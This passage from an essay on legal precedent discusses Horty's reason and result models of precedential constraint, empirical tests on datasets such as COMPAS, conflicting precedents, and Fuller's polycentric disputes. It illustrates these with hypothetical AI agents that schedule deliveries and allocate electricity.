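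These replies show that the two theories share a problem, but they don't solve it. Rigoni acknowledges this and gives an example. A court has held that keeping a 305-pound lion is a nuisance, and the next case involves a 300-pound lion. The precedent applies if the reason was that the first lion was very large, or weighed over 250 pounds, but not if the reason was that it weighed 305 pounds. Rigoni would look at how the court described the lion, but the court may have used several descriptions, and a rule theorist would have to choose among the same ones.

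Rigoni has a clearer advantage in explaining how distinguishing a precedent differs from overruling it. American trial courts may distinguish a higher court's precedents but may not overrule them. If the two were the same, precedent would constrain a trial judge no more than it constrains the highest court. On Rigoni's account, a judge can distinguish a precedent only if she finds a new reason in favour of the side she wants to win, and she cannot make a fact a reason just by wanting it to be one. In deciding whether Abel's shop is a nuisance, for example, it would matter that nine-tenths of the buildings in his residentially zoned neighbourhood are now commercial, but not that the plaintiff is called Tom instead of John. John Horty's formal model, on which Rigoni draws, makes this idea more exact.

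### When the precedents conflict

On Rigoni's test, the woman on the mobility scooter could be closer to either man. Suppose the motor, which she shares with both, has a weight of 1, and the quietness and practical need she shares with the gardener have a weight of 2 each. The outcome then depends on the weight given to the crowded path, which she shares with the man who paid the fine.

| Weight of the crowded path | Similarity to the fined man | Similarity to the gardener | Result |
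|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 | She goes free |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | Neither precedent binds |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | She pays a fine |

The two decisions do not fix that weight. If neither court announced a rule that covers the woman, rule theorists will say that the judge has no precedent to follow and must use moral judgment or make a new rule. The old decisions would still matter as facts, for instance because people have relied on them. Defenders of analogy expect the decisions to have more influence than that. If training teaches judges roughly the same weights, judges should agree about the woman's case more often than their moral and political views would suggest.

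Psychologists have not tested this directly, but some of their findings are relevant. Schauer and Spellman report strong evidence that people who draw analogies move straight from one particular to another without consciously retrieving a principle. Schauer and Spellman think some principle must lie behind the comparison, but it may be so familiar that the person doesn't notice it. This is a concession from Schauer, and it supports analogy as a description of how people think. It doesn't show that analogies constrain them, because the unnoticed principle could be one that suits the outcome a judge wants.

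Legal knowledge seems to affect which similarities people see. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), a British case, a woman found a decomposed snail in an opaque bottle of ginger beer. Schauer and Spellman expect a specialist in the law of injuries to see at once that the bottle is like a defective car, because the buyer could not have discovered the fault in either, and they expect most other people to miss the similarity. But Schauer and Spellman find no evidence that lawyers are better at analogy in general. People who have learned the solution to a problem in one field often fail to apply it to a similar problem in another. In one study, legal education had no statistically significant effect on verbal reasoning tests that included analogies. Experts may even use fewer analogies than beginners, because they know the underlying theory and can apply it directly.

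A more direct experiment would ask lawyers how they would decide a case if there were no precedents, and then give them a precedent with its facts and outcome but no stated reasons. Half would receive a version with the opposite outcome. If Schauer is right, lawyers who dislike the precedent's outcome will distinguish it, so reversing that outcome will make little difference to their decisions. If Rigoni is right, many will follow the precedent against their preference. The lawyers could then decide the mobility scooter case and write down the rule they used. If they agreed on the outcome but gave incompatible rules, that would be good evidence for Sunstein, whereas Alexander would expect lawyers whose rules conflicted to disagree about the outcome too.

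## How much a set of cases forces: the a fortiori account

Rigoni's similarity scores depend on numerical weights, and the two park decisions don't supply any. The philosopher John Horty developed a theory of precedent that doesn't need weights. In his theory, a decided case establishes only that some reasons outranked others, and later courts have to respect that ranking. The theory is exact enough to calculate which new cases a set of precedents settles and which it leaves open.

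Horty built on a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. In *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), Lamond argues that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. He thinks this makes better sense of distinguishing than the usual view that precedents create rules, because a court that makes an exception to a rule covering its case seems to break that rule. On Lamond's account, a court can accept the earlier judgment about certain reasons and still decide the other way when the new case presents a further reason.

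### How a precedent ranks reasons

Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, sets out Horty's definitions. A factor is a feature of a case that favours one side, and a situation is a set of factors. A precedent consists of a situation, an outcome, and the court's reason, which is one or more of the winning side's factors. The theory allows only two sides, so it doesn't directly cover decisions that affect many parties.

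The court's reason outranks every set of the losing side's factors present in the case. Any larger set of the winning side's factors that includes the reason also outranks them, since adding factors for a side cannot weaken that side. Suppose a precedent has facts *X*, reason *r* and outcome *s*. Then *V* outranks *U* whenever *V* is a set of factors for *s* that contains *r*, and *U* is a set of factors for the losing side contained in *X*.

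In Mullins's example, an airline refuses to let a passenger bring his pet crocodile on board. The crocodile is restrained, on a leash or in a cage, which favours the passenger, but the court rules for the airline because the animal is a safety or hygiene risk. That decision ranks the risk above the restraint. The next passenger has a dog that also poses a risk and is on a leash, but it is her assistance animal. Given the first ruling, the court cannot decide for her on the ground that the dog is restrained, but it can do so on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal, which the crocodile was not.

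A later ruling creates a ranking of its own, and a court may make any ruling that doesn't reverse an earlier ranking. An outcome is forced if every ruling for the other side, whatever its reason, would reverse one. This gives a simple test:

**A precedent for side *s* with reason *r* forces a new case for *s* when the new case contains *r* and contains no factor for the other side that the precedent lacked.**

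Suppose a new case meets both conditions and a judge wants to rule for the other side. Any reason she gives must consist of factors that were present in the precedent and lost to *r*. Since *r* is also present in the new case, her ruling would rank those factors above *r*, contradicting the precedent. But if the new case has even one extra factor for the other side, she can include it in her reason, and the precedent does not rank that reason against *r*.

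The test explains why the woman on the mobility scooter was a hard case. The fine for the petrol scooter does not force a fine for her, because her quiet motor and her difficulty walking count in her favour and the earlier rider had neither. The gardener's acquittal does not force an acquittal, because his path was not crowded. The theory reaches this result without weights, but it doesn't determine which way to decide her case.

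### A late delivery

Suppose an AI system schedules deliveries for a company and must decide whether to deliver a parcel tonight or in the morning. Three factors favour delivering tonight: the company promised a deadline (p1), the recipient's health depends on the parcel (p2), and waiting would cost the company money (p3). Two favour waiting: the delivery would wake residents (d1), and the driver is already over the permitted hours (d2).

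The system has two precedents, and in both the company had promised a deadline. In the first, waiting would have cost money, and the delivery would have woken residents. The decision was to wait, because of the residents. In the second, the recipient's health was at stake, and the driver was over the hours limit. The decision was to deliver, because of the recipient's health.

Tonight's case has a promised deadline, a recipient whose health is at stake, residents who would wake, and a driver who is over hours. The first precedent does not force the system to wait, because nobody's health was at stake in it. The second does not force it to deliver, because no residents would have woken. The system may therefore choose either outcome, but only some reasons for the choice are allowed.

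| Decision tonight | Reason | Permitted? | Situations forced afterwards, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Residents would wake | Yes | 20 |
| Wait | Driver is over hours | No, because health outranked this in the second precedent | – |
| Wait | Both | Yes | 18 |
| Deliver | Recipient's health | Yes | 24 |
| Deliver | Promised deadline | No, because waking residents outranked this in the first precedent | – |
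| Deliver | Both | Yes | 20 |

Five factors can combine in 32 ways, and the two precedents force the outcome in 16 of them. Five of the other 16 present no conflict because at least one side has no factors. The last column of the table shows how the choice of reason affects later decisions. If the system delivers because of the recipient's health, health will prevail in every future case with these five factors. If it waits because of both the residents and the driver's hours, that decision settles only two more combinations.

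So precedents can constrain the reasoning in a case even when they leave the outcome open. If a system waited tonight and cited only the driver's hours, it would reach a permissible outcome for a reason the precedents rule out. Checking only its outcomes would miss the mistake, which would matter later because the same reason would also justify waiting when the residents are away.

### Reasons and results

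Horty calls the theory described so far the reason model. He also defines a result model, which uses only the facts and outcome of a precedent, not the court's stated reason. In the result model, a precedent forces the outcome of a new case only if the new case has every factor that favoured the winner and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. This is a fortiori reasoning in the strict sense, because the new case must be at least as strong for the winning side in every respect.

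Suppose tomorrow's parcel matters for the recipient's health and the driver is over hours, but nobody promised a deadline. In the reason model, the second precedent forces delivery, because health was the reason for that decision and is present again. In the result model, the precedent doesn't force delivery, because the promise in the earlier case might have made the difference. The two delivery precedents force the outcome in 16 of the 32 situations in the reason model and in 12 in the result model.

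The result model is close to Goodhart's proposal that a precedent's authority lies in its material facts and outcome. It is also the natural model for a list of cases with no recorded reasons. The same decisions give more guidance under the reason model, but only if later decision-makers accept the reason the first one gave.

Neither model is stated in terms of rules, but both may differ less from rule-based models than they seem to. Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) proves that two apparently different models of precedent, one based on modifying rules and the other on ranking reasons, are equivalent. McBride's *No Reasons* (2018) argues that the core of Lamond's account also matches Joseph Raz's account of precedents as rules that later courts may narrow, and that Lamond needs contestable assumptions to reach his account.

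Because the two views are equivalent, comparing the rulings they permit cannot decide between them. Horty still prefers rankings because they explain why a court that narrows a rule must preserve the old outcome. If it didn't, it would reverse the earlier court's ranking. *The Logic of Precedent* (Horty, 2025) describes the common law as a shared ranking of reasons, to which each court adds a little when it decides a case.

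### Counting what precedents force

The test also lets us count. Suppose there are ten possible factors on each side, and that each is either present or absent. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible situations. Take a precedent whose reason has two factors and which had three opposing factors. A new case falls under it if both factors in the reason are present, which leaves the other eight on that side free to vary, and if its opposing factors all come from the original three. That gives

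2⁸ × 2³ = 2,048 situations,

or about 0.2% of the total. A hundred such precedents force at most 204,800 situations, which is 19.5%. The true figure is probably lower because some of them will overlap.

In general, with *n* possible factors on each side, a precedent with *k* factors in its reason and *m* opposing factors forces a share of 2^(*m* − *n* − *k*) of all situations. One more possible factor on each side halves that share. With twenty on each side, the same hundred precedents would force at most 0.02%. A single precedent can still force a large share. With ten possible factors on each side, a decision in which one factor prevailed against all ten opposing factors would force half of all situations. Precedents are therefore most informative when a few factors defeated many opposing ones.

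These figures are based on every combination of factors being equally likely, but in real cases some combinations are more common than others. If nine out of ten late deliveries involved only a promised deadline and sleeping residents, the first delivery precedent would settle all nine. A hundred precedents about common situations could easily decide most of the cases that arise, even if they cover a small share of the possible combinations. The low percentages matter most for a decision-maker who faces unusual combinations, because precedents about common situations help little with those.

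### Factors nobody has seen before

More precedents can raise these percentages, but they can't help with every kind of case. Suppose a parcel contains a live animal, which favours delivering tonight, and the street is flooded, which favours waiting. Neither factor appears in any earlier case. A precedent for delivering cannot force delivery, because the flood is a factor for waiting that the precedent lacked. A precedent for waiting cannot force waiting, because the animal is a factor for delivering that the precedent lacked. This argument doesn't depend on how many precedents there are, so:

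**No set of precedents can force a case that has, on each side, a factor that is new to the set.**

The result holds in both models, but only if there is something new on each side. If the street is flooded but the parcel is ordinary, precedents for waiting can still force the system to wait, since the flood only strengthens the case for waiting. The old rankings also still restrict the reasons the system may give. With a flood, a live animal, a sick recipient and a tired driver, it may not give the driver's hours alone as its reason for waiting. But it can always cite the flood or the animal without contradicting any precedent.

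A similar result holds for quantities such as age. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) considers people classed as at high or low risk of reoffending. It assumes that being younger and having more previous offences both point towards high risk. However many people have been classed, we can imagine someone a year older than anyone classed as high risk, with one more offence than anyone classed as low risk. This person's age stops any high-risk case from forcing a high-risk label, and their number of offences stops any low-risk case from forcing a low-risk label.

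They found that they could complete one such list with a single extra case if they treated everyone over a certain age as the same age. But this stipulates in advance that further differences in age don't matter, much as Hart's formalist stipulates what counts as a vehicle.

A more promising approach is to describe new facts in familiar terms. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025), in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, discuss models that group basic factors under more abstract ones. In one of their examples, a boy called Max folded his clothes and his parents let him have ice cream. His sister Emma made her bed. If the parents look only at these facts, Max's case doesn't force a decision about Emma, because she didn't fold any clothes. But if they count both chores as tidying the room, his case forces them to give her ice cream too.

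Trevor Bench-Capon objects that facts under the same heading can differ in strength. Suppose Max had also been inattentive in class and Emma had interrupted her teacher. Both misbehaved at school, but Emma arguably behaved worse. Prakken and van Woerkom reply that one can record how badly each child misbehaved, not just whether they did. Max's case then no longer forces the parents to give Emma ice cream.

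This seems a good reply, and it means a new fact need not leave a decision-maker without guidance. If a delivery would wake a dog instead of the residents, the system might class the dog's barking as another kind of disturbance. But the precedents don't determine whether the barking belongs in that class or how serious it is. Someone still has to decide that, just as someone has to decide whether a toy car is a vehicle.

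### What happens with real data

Van Woerkom and colleagues also tested how well the result model describes actual datasets. They treated each row as a precedent, with the recorded features as its facts and the label as its outcome. For example, a row that labels a 30-year-old with five previous offences high-risk forces the same label for a 24-year-old with ten. They used logistic regression, a statistical method, to decide which label higher values of each feature favour.

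They report how many cases in each dataset are "landmarks", meaning no other case forces their actual outcome, and how many are consistent, meaning no other case forces the opposite outcome. The percentages below follow from those figures. A case can count in both columns, because different precedents may force opposite outcomes.

| Dataset | Cases | Another case forces the actual outcome | Another case forces the opposite outcome |
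|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving a fictional telephone company | 7,010 | 14.3% | 4.4% |
| University admissions, partly synthetic | 500 | 82.0% | 8.8% |
| Hypothetical mushroom samples | 8,124 | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| Reoffending within two years (COMPAS) | 5,873 | 98.5% | 91.9% |
| COMPAS ages and prior offences, relabelled by a fixed rule | 907 | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| Dutch law on compensation for wrongful acts, labelled by a formula | 1,024 | 98.2% | 1.4% |
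| Fictional welfare benefit, labelled by a formula | 99,988 | 99.5% | 51.5% |

In five of the seven datasets, other cases force the actual outcome of more than 98% of the cases. A few cases force most of these outcomes. The 23 landmarks among the 8,124 mushrooms force everything that the full set forces, and six landmarks do the same in the relabelled COMPAS data. This supports the idea that a small number of well-placed precedents can settle a great deal. But most of these datasets contain thousands of cases with only a few features each, so we can't infer from them how much a hundred precedents would settle in a new field.

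COMPAS is a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, and the dataset named after it is the only clearly real one here. It fits the model very badly. One landmark is a 49-year-old woman with no previous offences, charged with a misdemeanour, who did reoffend. Most other people in the data were younger and had worse records, so her case forces the label "will reoffend" for about 5,000 of them, including 2,296 who did not. Another landmark is a 23-year-old man with eleven previous offences who did not reoffend, and his case forces the label "will not reoffend" for 4,036 people.

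The labels record what people did, and people don't follow precedent when they commit crimes, so this result doesn't show that courts contradict themselves nine times out of ten. Van Woerkom and colleagues also make this point. When they kept only age and previous offences and replaced the labels with the output of a simple rule for judging risk, every contradiction disappeared. But the original data do show how many other cases one odd case can affect. A single mistaken decision in favour of a very weak claim would force the same result for every stronger claim.

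The telephone data illustrate a different problem. The cases rarely contradict each other, mainly because they rarely bear on each other. But when van Woerkom and colleagues used simple correlations to decide which outcome each feature favoured, the same customers and decisions gave a very different result. Other cases forced the actual outcome for 82.0% of the customers and the opposite outcome for 40.8%. So how much a set of cases forces can depend heavily on which outcomes its features are taken to favour, and someone has to judge that before applying the model.

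Some features favour neither side by themselves. Under the fictional welfare benefit, people visiting a spouse in hospital qualify if the hospital is near and the spouse is an in-patient, or if it is far away and the spouse is an out-patient. Greater distance therefore counts for the claim in some cases and against it in others, which a model with fixed directions can't represent. When van Woerkom and colleagues removed distance and the two other features without a fixed direction, and relabelled the cases to match, the contradictions disappeared. They also quote an older example in which rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but together may be a reason to go.

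None of these datasets consists of rulings by judges who were trying to follow one another. The results are good evidence that the a fortiori model works when each feature consistently favors the same outcome and whoever assigns the outcomes respects that. They don't show how often real courts meet those conditions.

### When the precedents clash

Horty's basic definition assumes that the precedents don't already contradict each other. In any large body of law some probably do, and the definition then forbids every possible ruling, because the precedents would remain inconsistent whatever the court did. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, studies a weaker requirement, suggested by Horty, that a court not add any *new* contradiction. She proves that under this requirement a court always has at least one permissible ruling and never has a duty to rule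 for both sides.

Under her test, a proposed ruling is impermissible only if it has a defeater and no supporter. A defeater is a precedent for the other side that the ruling would contradict. A supporter is a precedent for the same side that was no stronger than the proposed ruling, meaning that it rested on a reason the new ruling also includes and that its opposing factors included all those in the new case.

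One of her examples concerns people who moved abroad and want to pay income tax in their new country. Mr A had a permanent job there but had stayed only one month, and he lost because of the short stay. Mrs B also had a permanent job and a one-month stay, plus a local bank account, and she won because of the job. These decisions contradict each other about whether a job outranks a short stay. Mr C then applies with a permanent job and a one-month stay, but he also owns a house in his home country.

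Despite the contradiction, the court has to rule against Mr C, because a ruling for him would contradict Mr A's case. Mrs B's case doesn't support him, because she had no house at home to count against her. So a contradiction between two precedents need not leave the court free to decide every similar case either way.

Sometimes both rulings have defeaters and supporters. Canavotto suggests preferring the ruling with fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. This is a sensible rough guide, but it isn't clear why the number of precedents should matter so much. If three courts copied the same mistake from a fourth, their agreement would add little to the argument for that ruling.

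Counting can also end in a tie. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give an example about trade secrets. In one case, the owner of a secret had taken security measures but had also disclosed the secret to outsiders, and competitors could work it out from the product. The owner won. In a second case, the owner had taken security measures and the defendant had obtained the secret by deceit, but competitors could again work it out from the product. The defendant won, although the owner's case was stronger than in the first. If a new dispute has all four factors, the first precedent forces a ruling for the owner and the second forces one for the defendant.

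Di Florio and colleagues resolve such conflicts as common law courts usually do, by following the most recent decision of the higher court. Their earlier paper, *When Precedents Clash* (2024), also excludes precedents overruled by a court with the power to do so and those decided in ignorance of a binding authority. This can produce a definite answer where counting doesn't. But the answer comes from rules about which courts have authority. If the courts had decided the two cases in the opposite order, the answer could be different even though the facts and reasons would be the same.

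### Can a later court change the reason?

In the reason model, a precedent gets its additional force from the reason the first court gave, but later courts sometimes replace that reason with a narrower one. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation. Suppose the court lets the passenger bring her assistance dog because it is an assistance animal. A later court faces an assistance dog that is not on a leash and wants to rule for the airline. It says the earlier decision depended on the first dog being both an assistance animal and on a leash, so the precedent no longer covers the new dog.

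Courts do this in practice. English law once had a doctrine of common employment, under which an employer was not liable when one employee injured another. According to Mullins, the House of Lords avoided the doctrine by reading earlier precedents as limited to employees engaged in the same activity.

If courts may do this without restriction, they can replace every reason with the full list of factors that favoured the winner. Mullins proves that the reason model then forces the same outcomes as the result model. In the delivery example, someone could say that the second precedent depended on the promised deadline as well as the recipient's health, which would reduce the forced situations from 16 to 12. The reduction can be much larger. Suppose the winning side had four factors in each of the hundred precedents counted above, and each court gave two as its reason. If later courts insist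 on all four, the maximum share of situations forced falls from 19.5% to 4.9%.

One reply is that the later court is only distinguishing the precedent, because the lack of a leash is a new factor for the airline. Mullins thinks this reply works for the dog but not in general. If a defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees to get a trade secret, that favours the plaintiff, but the absence of a bribe does not favour the defendant. A court may also not know whether a factor was present, and it can't assume that the factor was absent.

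Horty regards restrictive reinterpretation as a form of overruling, and his reason for separating it from distinguishing is persuasive. A court that distinguishes a precedent keeps the old ranking and adds a new one, whereas a court that reinterprets a precedent deletes part of the old ranking, such as an earlier court's decision that an assistance animal outranks a safety risk. Mullins agrees that this is overruling, but of a limited kind, since the later court must still accept the precedent's facts and outcome. He suggests allowing it only to courts that have the power to overrule.

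Mullins also thinks other cases make a reinterpretation harder to defend. Suppose a second court has allowed a dog because it was an assistance animal, and this dog had its own ticket but no leash. A later court that wants to exclude dogs without leashes can't say that both decisions depended on a leash. It could say that the first depended on the leash and the second on the ticket. Mullins considers making this formally impermissible, but is more inclined to say that it would look opportunistic and be hard to justify.

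I think he is right not to make it a formal requirement, since a court might have a good explanation for treating the two cases differently. But then courts keep to the stated reason partly because they expect to have to justify themselves to other people. A decision-maker that never has to explain how it reads old cases could narrow each of them separately whenever it was convenient.

Even then, some constraint would remain. Mullins proves that no permitted reinterpretation can remove an outcome that the result model forces. If the new facts are at least as strong in every respect for the side that won the precedent, the court has to follow the precedent or openly reject it. The proof assumes that everyone agrees on which factors were present and which side each one favours. A judge who can add factors to the list at will can still avoid following any precedent, and rule theorists would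 say that whatever determines the list functions as a rule. Horty's theory does not explain where the list comes from, but once we have one, we can check precisely whether a judge has kept to the rankings that earlier cases established.

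## Why conflicts among many parties are hardest to settle by precedent

Horty's theory and the model that Di Florio and colleagues use both allow only two sides to a case. But sharing out hospital beds or electricity involves many parties, and what one party gets changes what is left for several others. Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, argued that courts cannot properly settle some problems of this sort. Such conflicts may therefore be more than two-sided disputes with extra factors to weigh.

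### The spider's web

Fuller starts from how people take part in a decision. Voters vote, parties to a contract bargain, and people in court present evidence and reasoned arguments to someone who has to listen. He judges whether a task suits a court by asking whether presenting evidence and arguments would still be a meaningful way to take part.

In one of Fuller's examples, a wealthy woman called Timken left a mixed collection of paintings to the Metropolitan Museum and the National Gallery "in equal shares", without saying which museum should get what. If the Gallery gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more. Its lawyer can't argue for the Cézanne without knowing where the other pictures will go, so the museums have no definite issue to argue about. Fuller expected a judge to end up mediating, or to let one museum divide the collection in two and the other choose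 a share.

He called such problems polycentric, meaning many-centred, and compared them to a spider's web. Pulling one strand changes the tension throughout, and pulling twice as hard may snap a strand and produce a different pattern. If a court in a socialist economy raised the price of aluminium, demand would shift for thirty kinds of steel and twenty kinds of plastic, and each shift would have further effects. A rise of three cents might affect different people from a rise of four, so the court couldn't decide whom to hear until it had chosen a price.

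The ten paintings are hard to divide between the two museums because the best place for each depends on where the others go. A past decision to give the Gallery a Renoir is therefore a poor guide unless the rest of the collection was similar. A judge would have to compare whole divisions, of which there are 1,024, rather than settle ten separate disputes. The number of parties cannot be the source of this difficulty, since there are only two.

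### Hart on fair rates

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart reaches a related conclusion by imagining a legislature that tells an industry to charge only a "fair rate" and leaves an administrative body to work out what that means. Everyone can recognise a rate that holds the public to ransom for a vital service, or one too low to give anyone a reason to run the business. The rates people actually propose fall between these extremes. Hart says the body must use its discretion there, and that it can look only for "a reasonable compromise between many conflicting interests", not for one uniquely correct answer.

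He gives little argument for this. Dworkin could reply that customers and investors have rights and that one rate respects them best. But then there would have to be a fact about whether 14.2 pence is fairer than 14.3, which is hard to believe if some of the values involved are incommensurable.

Hart treats fair rates as an extreme case of a familiar difficulty, since people can foresee the relevant combinations of facts better in some fields than in others. This suggests that conflicts among many parties are harder than other cases but not different in kind, though a numerical example gives some reason to doubt that.

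### Sharing a hundred megawatts

An AI agent has to share 100 megawatts of electricity among a hospital that asks for 60, a factory that asks for 50 and a housing estate that asks for 40. Three earlier rulings were made on days when power was even scarcer and only two of these users were competing for it. In each ruling, the winner got everything it asked for and the loser got what was left.

- The hospital came before the factory, because its operating theatres were full.
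- The factory came before the estate, because its furnace would have cracked if it had cooled, and the evening was warm.
- The estate came before the hospital, because the night was freezing and the hospital had its own generators.

If the agent reads these rulings as priorities between the parties, the priorities form a circle, and following any two breaks the third. The agent can avoid the circle by finding a relevant difference between tonight's case and one of the earlier ones, but it could find such a difference for each of them.

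| Rulings the agent follows | Ruling it sets aside | Difference it can cite | Hospital | Factory | Estate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital before factory, factory before estate | Estate before hospital | One of the hospital's generators is broken | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Factory before estate, estate before hospital | Hospital before factory | The operating theatres are half empty | 10 | 50 | 40 |
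| Estate before hospital, hospital before factory | Factory before estate | The night is freezing, not warm | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The rulings don't determine which difference matters most. Many people would refuse to leave a hospital with 10 megawatts, and they may be right, but their view of how important hospitals are would not come from the rulings, one of which went against the hospital.

Horty could object that the rulings ranked particular circumstances rather than the parties themselves: full operating theatres above a furnace, a furnace above homes on a warm evening, and freezing homes above a hospital with working generators. Those rankings are consistent, so none of the rulings has to be a mistake. But they don't rank a half-empty hospital with a broken generator against either a furnace or a freezing estate, so they don't determine an outcome.

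The late parcel case had no forced outcome either, but the system had only two options. Here, even if the agent allocates only whole megawatts, it can share out all the power in 1,271 ways without giving any party more than it requested. The agent might cut every request by a third, which gives the hospital 40 megawatts, the factory 33.3 and the estate 26.7. That looks like the kind of compromise Hart had in mind, but it departs from all three rulings because it gives no party priority over another.

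More two-party rulings may not settle a conflict among many parties. Three parties make three pairs, and if each ruling could go either way, two of the eight possible patterns are circles. Five parties make ten pairs, and only 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns fit a single ranking of all five. Real rulings aren't random, so circles should be rarer than this, but they become easier to create as parties join. In this respect, many-party conflicts seem different in kind. If only the hospital and the factory are in dispute, a ruling on which comes first settles who gets power first, but once the estate is involved, rulings on every pair may still not produce an order.

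### Circles among creditors

Courts have faced such circles since at least 1752, mostly in disputes over who gets paid first when a debtor cannot pay everyone. Wood's *Circular Priorities in Secured Transactions Law* describes ten situations that seem to produce circles in Canadian law. The circles arise because priority rules usually compare two creditors at a time.

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *In Re 250 Bell Road, Etc* (1978) concerned $66,679.50 left over from a forced sale of property. A firm called Boenning had the oldest claim but failed to enter a document in the public index. John McCoy had lent money knowing about that claim, so he ranked after Boenning. Michael Margolies and a company called Jay Vending ranked after McCoy because their claims were later, but they ranked ahead of Boenning because nobody showed that they had known about its claim.

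Each of the three courts broke the circle differently. The trial court paid the oldest claim first. The Superior Court used a formula from Judge Dixon's 1881 dissent, which gives each later creditor what would remain after the claim directly ahead of it and leaves the rest to the first creditor. The Supreme Court put the loss on the party at fault, so Margolies and Jay Vending could take Boenning's place up to the value of its claim. The table gives approximate payments, assuming that Margolies's mortgage was valid, a question the Supreme Court left to the trial court.

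| Court | Boenning | McCoy | Margolies | Jay Vending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial court | $48,500 | $16,500 | $0 | $0 |
| Superior Court | $13,500 | $16,500 | $17,500 | $17,500 |
| Supreme Court | $10,000 | $16,500 | $17,500 | $21,000 |

The Supreme Court limited its ruling to circles caused by a failure to file. Later courts have a precedent for those circles, but it would not help the agent allocate the electricity, because the hospital, the factory and the estate did nothing wrong.

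Wood says these circles have too many solutions and there is little agreement about which is best. He compares the solutions by criteria such as simplicity, predictability and the incentives they create. He prefers a version of the Supreme Court's approach, and falls back on the order in which the claims arose if nobody is at fault. His criteria are sensible for commercial lending, but he takes them from the general aims of commercial law rather than from the conflicting priorities themselves.

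Dates would also settle the electricity case. If the agent preferred later precedents, as Di Florio and colleagues do, it would drop the oldest of the three rulings. The hospital would then get 10 megawatts if its win over the factory was the oldest ruling and 60 otherwise, regardless of how much anyone needs the power tonight.

A court could also choose a solution arbitrarily and let later courts follow it. Wood finds this unhelpful, since a judge won't want to decide by tossing a coin. An arbitrary choice would still make the next circle of the same type easy to resolve. So precedents can settle many-party conflicts that recur, once someone has decided one without relying on precedent.

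### How courts cope

Fuller wrote that polycentricity is often a matter of degree and almost every case has some polycentric element. Suppose a court holds a railway negligent because it did not build an underpass at one crossing. If the other crossings are no different, the railway will have to build underpasses along the whole line, and accidents during the work may kill more people than the underpasses save. Fuller thought courts could handle such effects better if they read precedents loosely and reformulated them as new problems appeared. Roach (2016), in *Polycentricity and Queue Jumping in Public Law Remedies*, also interprets Fuller as allowing courts to take on polycentric problems if they proceed cautiously and rely on negotiation between the parties.

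Fuller borrowed the word "polycentric" from Michael Polanyi, who used it quite differently. According to Swaminathan, Polanyi meant a way of deciding in which many people adjust their decisions to what they expect the others to accept, and he considered the common law a prime example. Fuller comes close to this idea in his remark about loose precedents, because he treats a line of cases as a joint effort over time.

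Theil (2015), in *Polycentricity*, is much less worried about courts. Legislatures and managers also cause effects they didn't foresee and affect people they never heard from, so he thinks the objection would count against every way of making decisions. He adds that courts have coped with polycentric problems for centuries. He cites *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which the US Supreme Court's ruling on a few children's enrolment made school segregation laws unconstitutional across the country. Legislatures had failed those children, partly because segregated states kept many black citizens from voting.

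*Brown* shows that a ruling with enormous side effects can be right. But the Court had to answer a yes-or-no question, whether a state may segregate its schools. Deciding which pupils, teachers and buses should then go where is much more like dividing the paintings.

When courts must deal directly with scarce resources, they often let someone else decide how to divide them. In *Confronting the problem of polycentricity in enforcing the socio-economic rights*, Mbazira discusses the case of Mr Soobramoney, a South African with incurable kidney failure who claimed dialysis at a public hospital. Treating one patient twice a week cost about 60,000 rand a year, and the Constitutional Court reasoned that everyone in his position would have the same claim. It accepted the hospital's policy of keeping its machines for patients who could recover.

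British judges take a similar approach to welfare spending, which Kivotidis (2025) criticizes in *Market constitutionalism and social rights*. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court, reviewing a cap on benefits, asked only whether the cap manifestly lacked a reasonable foundation. In both countries, the judges decided a case affecting many parties by checking that someone else's division of resources was tolerable. This let them rule out Hart's extremes without having to choose among the options in between.

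Noonan, Lipson and Simon (2019), in *Reforming Institutions*, describe how a bankruptcy court can get the managers and creditors of a large insolvent American company to negotiate a plan for the whole business. Judges use similar methods to reform prisons and police departments. Noonan and colleagues also answer the objection about the spider's web. A strict deadline for new welfare applications may take staff away from existing cases, but a plan for the whole agency makes people consider both tasks together. They also cite a study in which 70% of large companies that reorganised this way survived, either independently or as identifiable parts of other companies.

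This is good evidence that courts can manage polycentric problems, but precedent determines little of the outcome. The parties negotiate most of it, and in bankruptcy they bargain within existing priority rules.

### When the parties are absent

Each of these solutions has greater drawbacks when an AI agent has to allocate power within seconds and nobody from the hospital, the factory or the estate is there. Loose precedents work for courts because a later case can correct an earlier one. An agent that allocates power every few minutes might repeat a bad decision hundreds of times before anyone complained. The South African court could defer to the policy of the hospital that had to ration its machines, but the agent is in that hospital's position and has no policy to defer to unless its operator has written one.

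A hearing takes time, but the agent could instead assemble each party's best arguments from meter readings and past complaints. This might well improve its decision, but it would still fail Fuller's test, because the agent would be choosing the arguments as well as judging them, and a resident who had started dialysis at home last week would have no way to mention it. Hearing the parties afterwards could improve the agent's next decision, but it couldn't undo the harm to a ward that had lost power.

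Negotiation could be fast enough if software bargained for each party. But the hospital and the factory could probably afford better software than the residents, and Theil points out that markets work badly when bargaining power is very unequal. Two parties might also make a deal at the third's expense. Wood warns that bargaining among creditors can undermine even a settled judicial solution.

An allocation formula probably has the fewest drawbacks, if the parties have a hearing before anyone adopts it. Hart's administrative body similarly may hold an inquiry and hear arguments before it fixes a rate. The agent can then apply the formula at once, and anyone can check the result. But if the formula cuts every request by the same proportion, parties can gain by exaggerating their requests. If the estate asked for 80 megawatts instead of 40, its share would rise from 26.7 to 42.1, and the hospital's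 would fall from 40 to 31.6.

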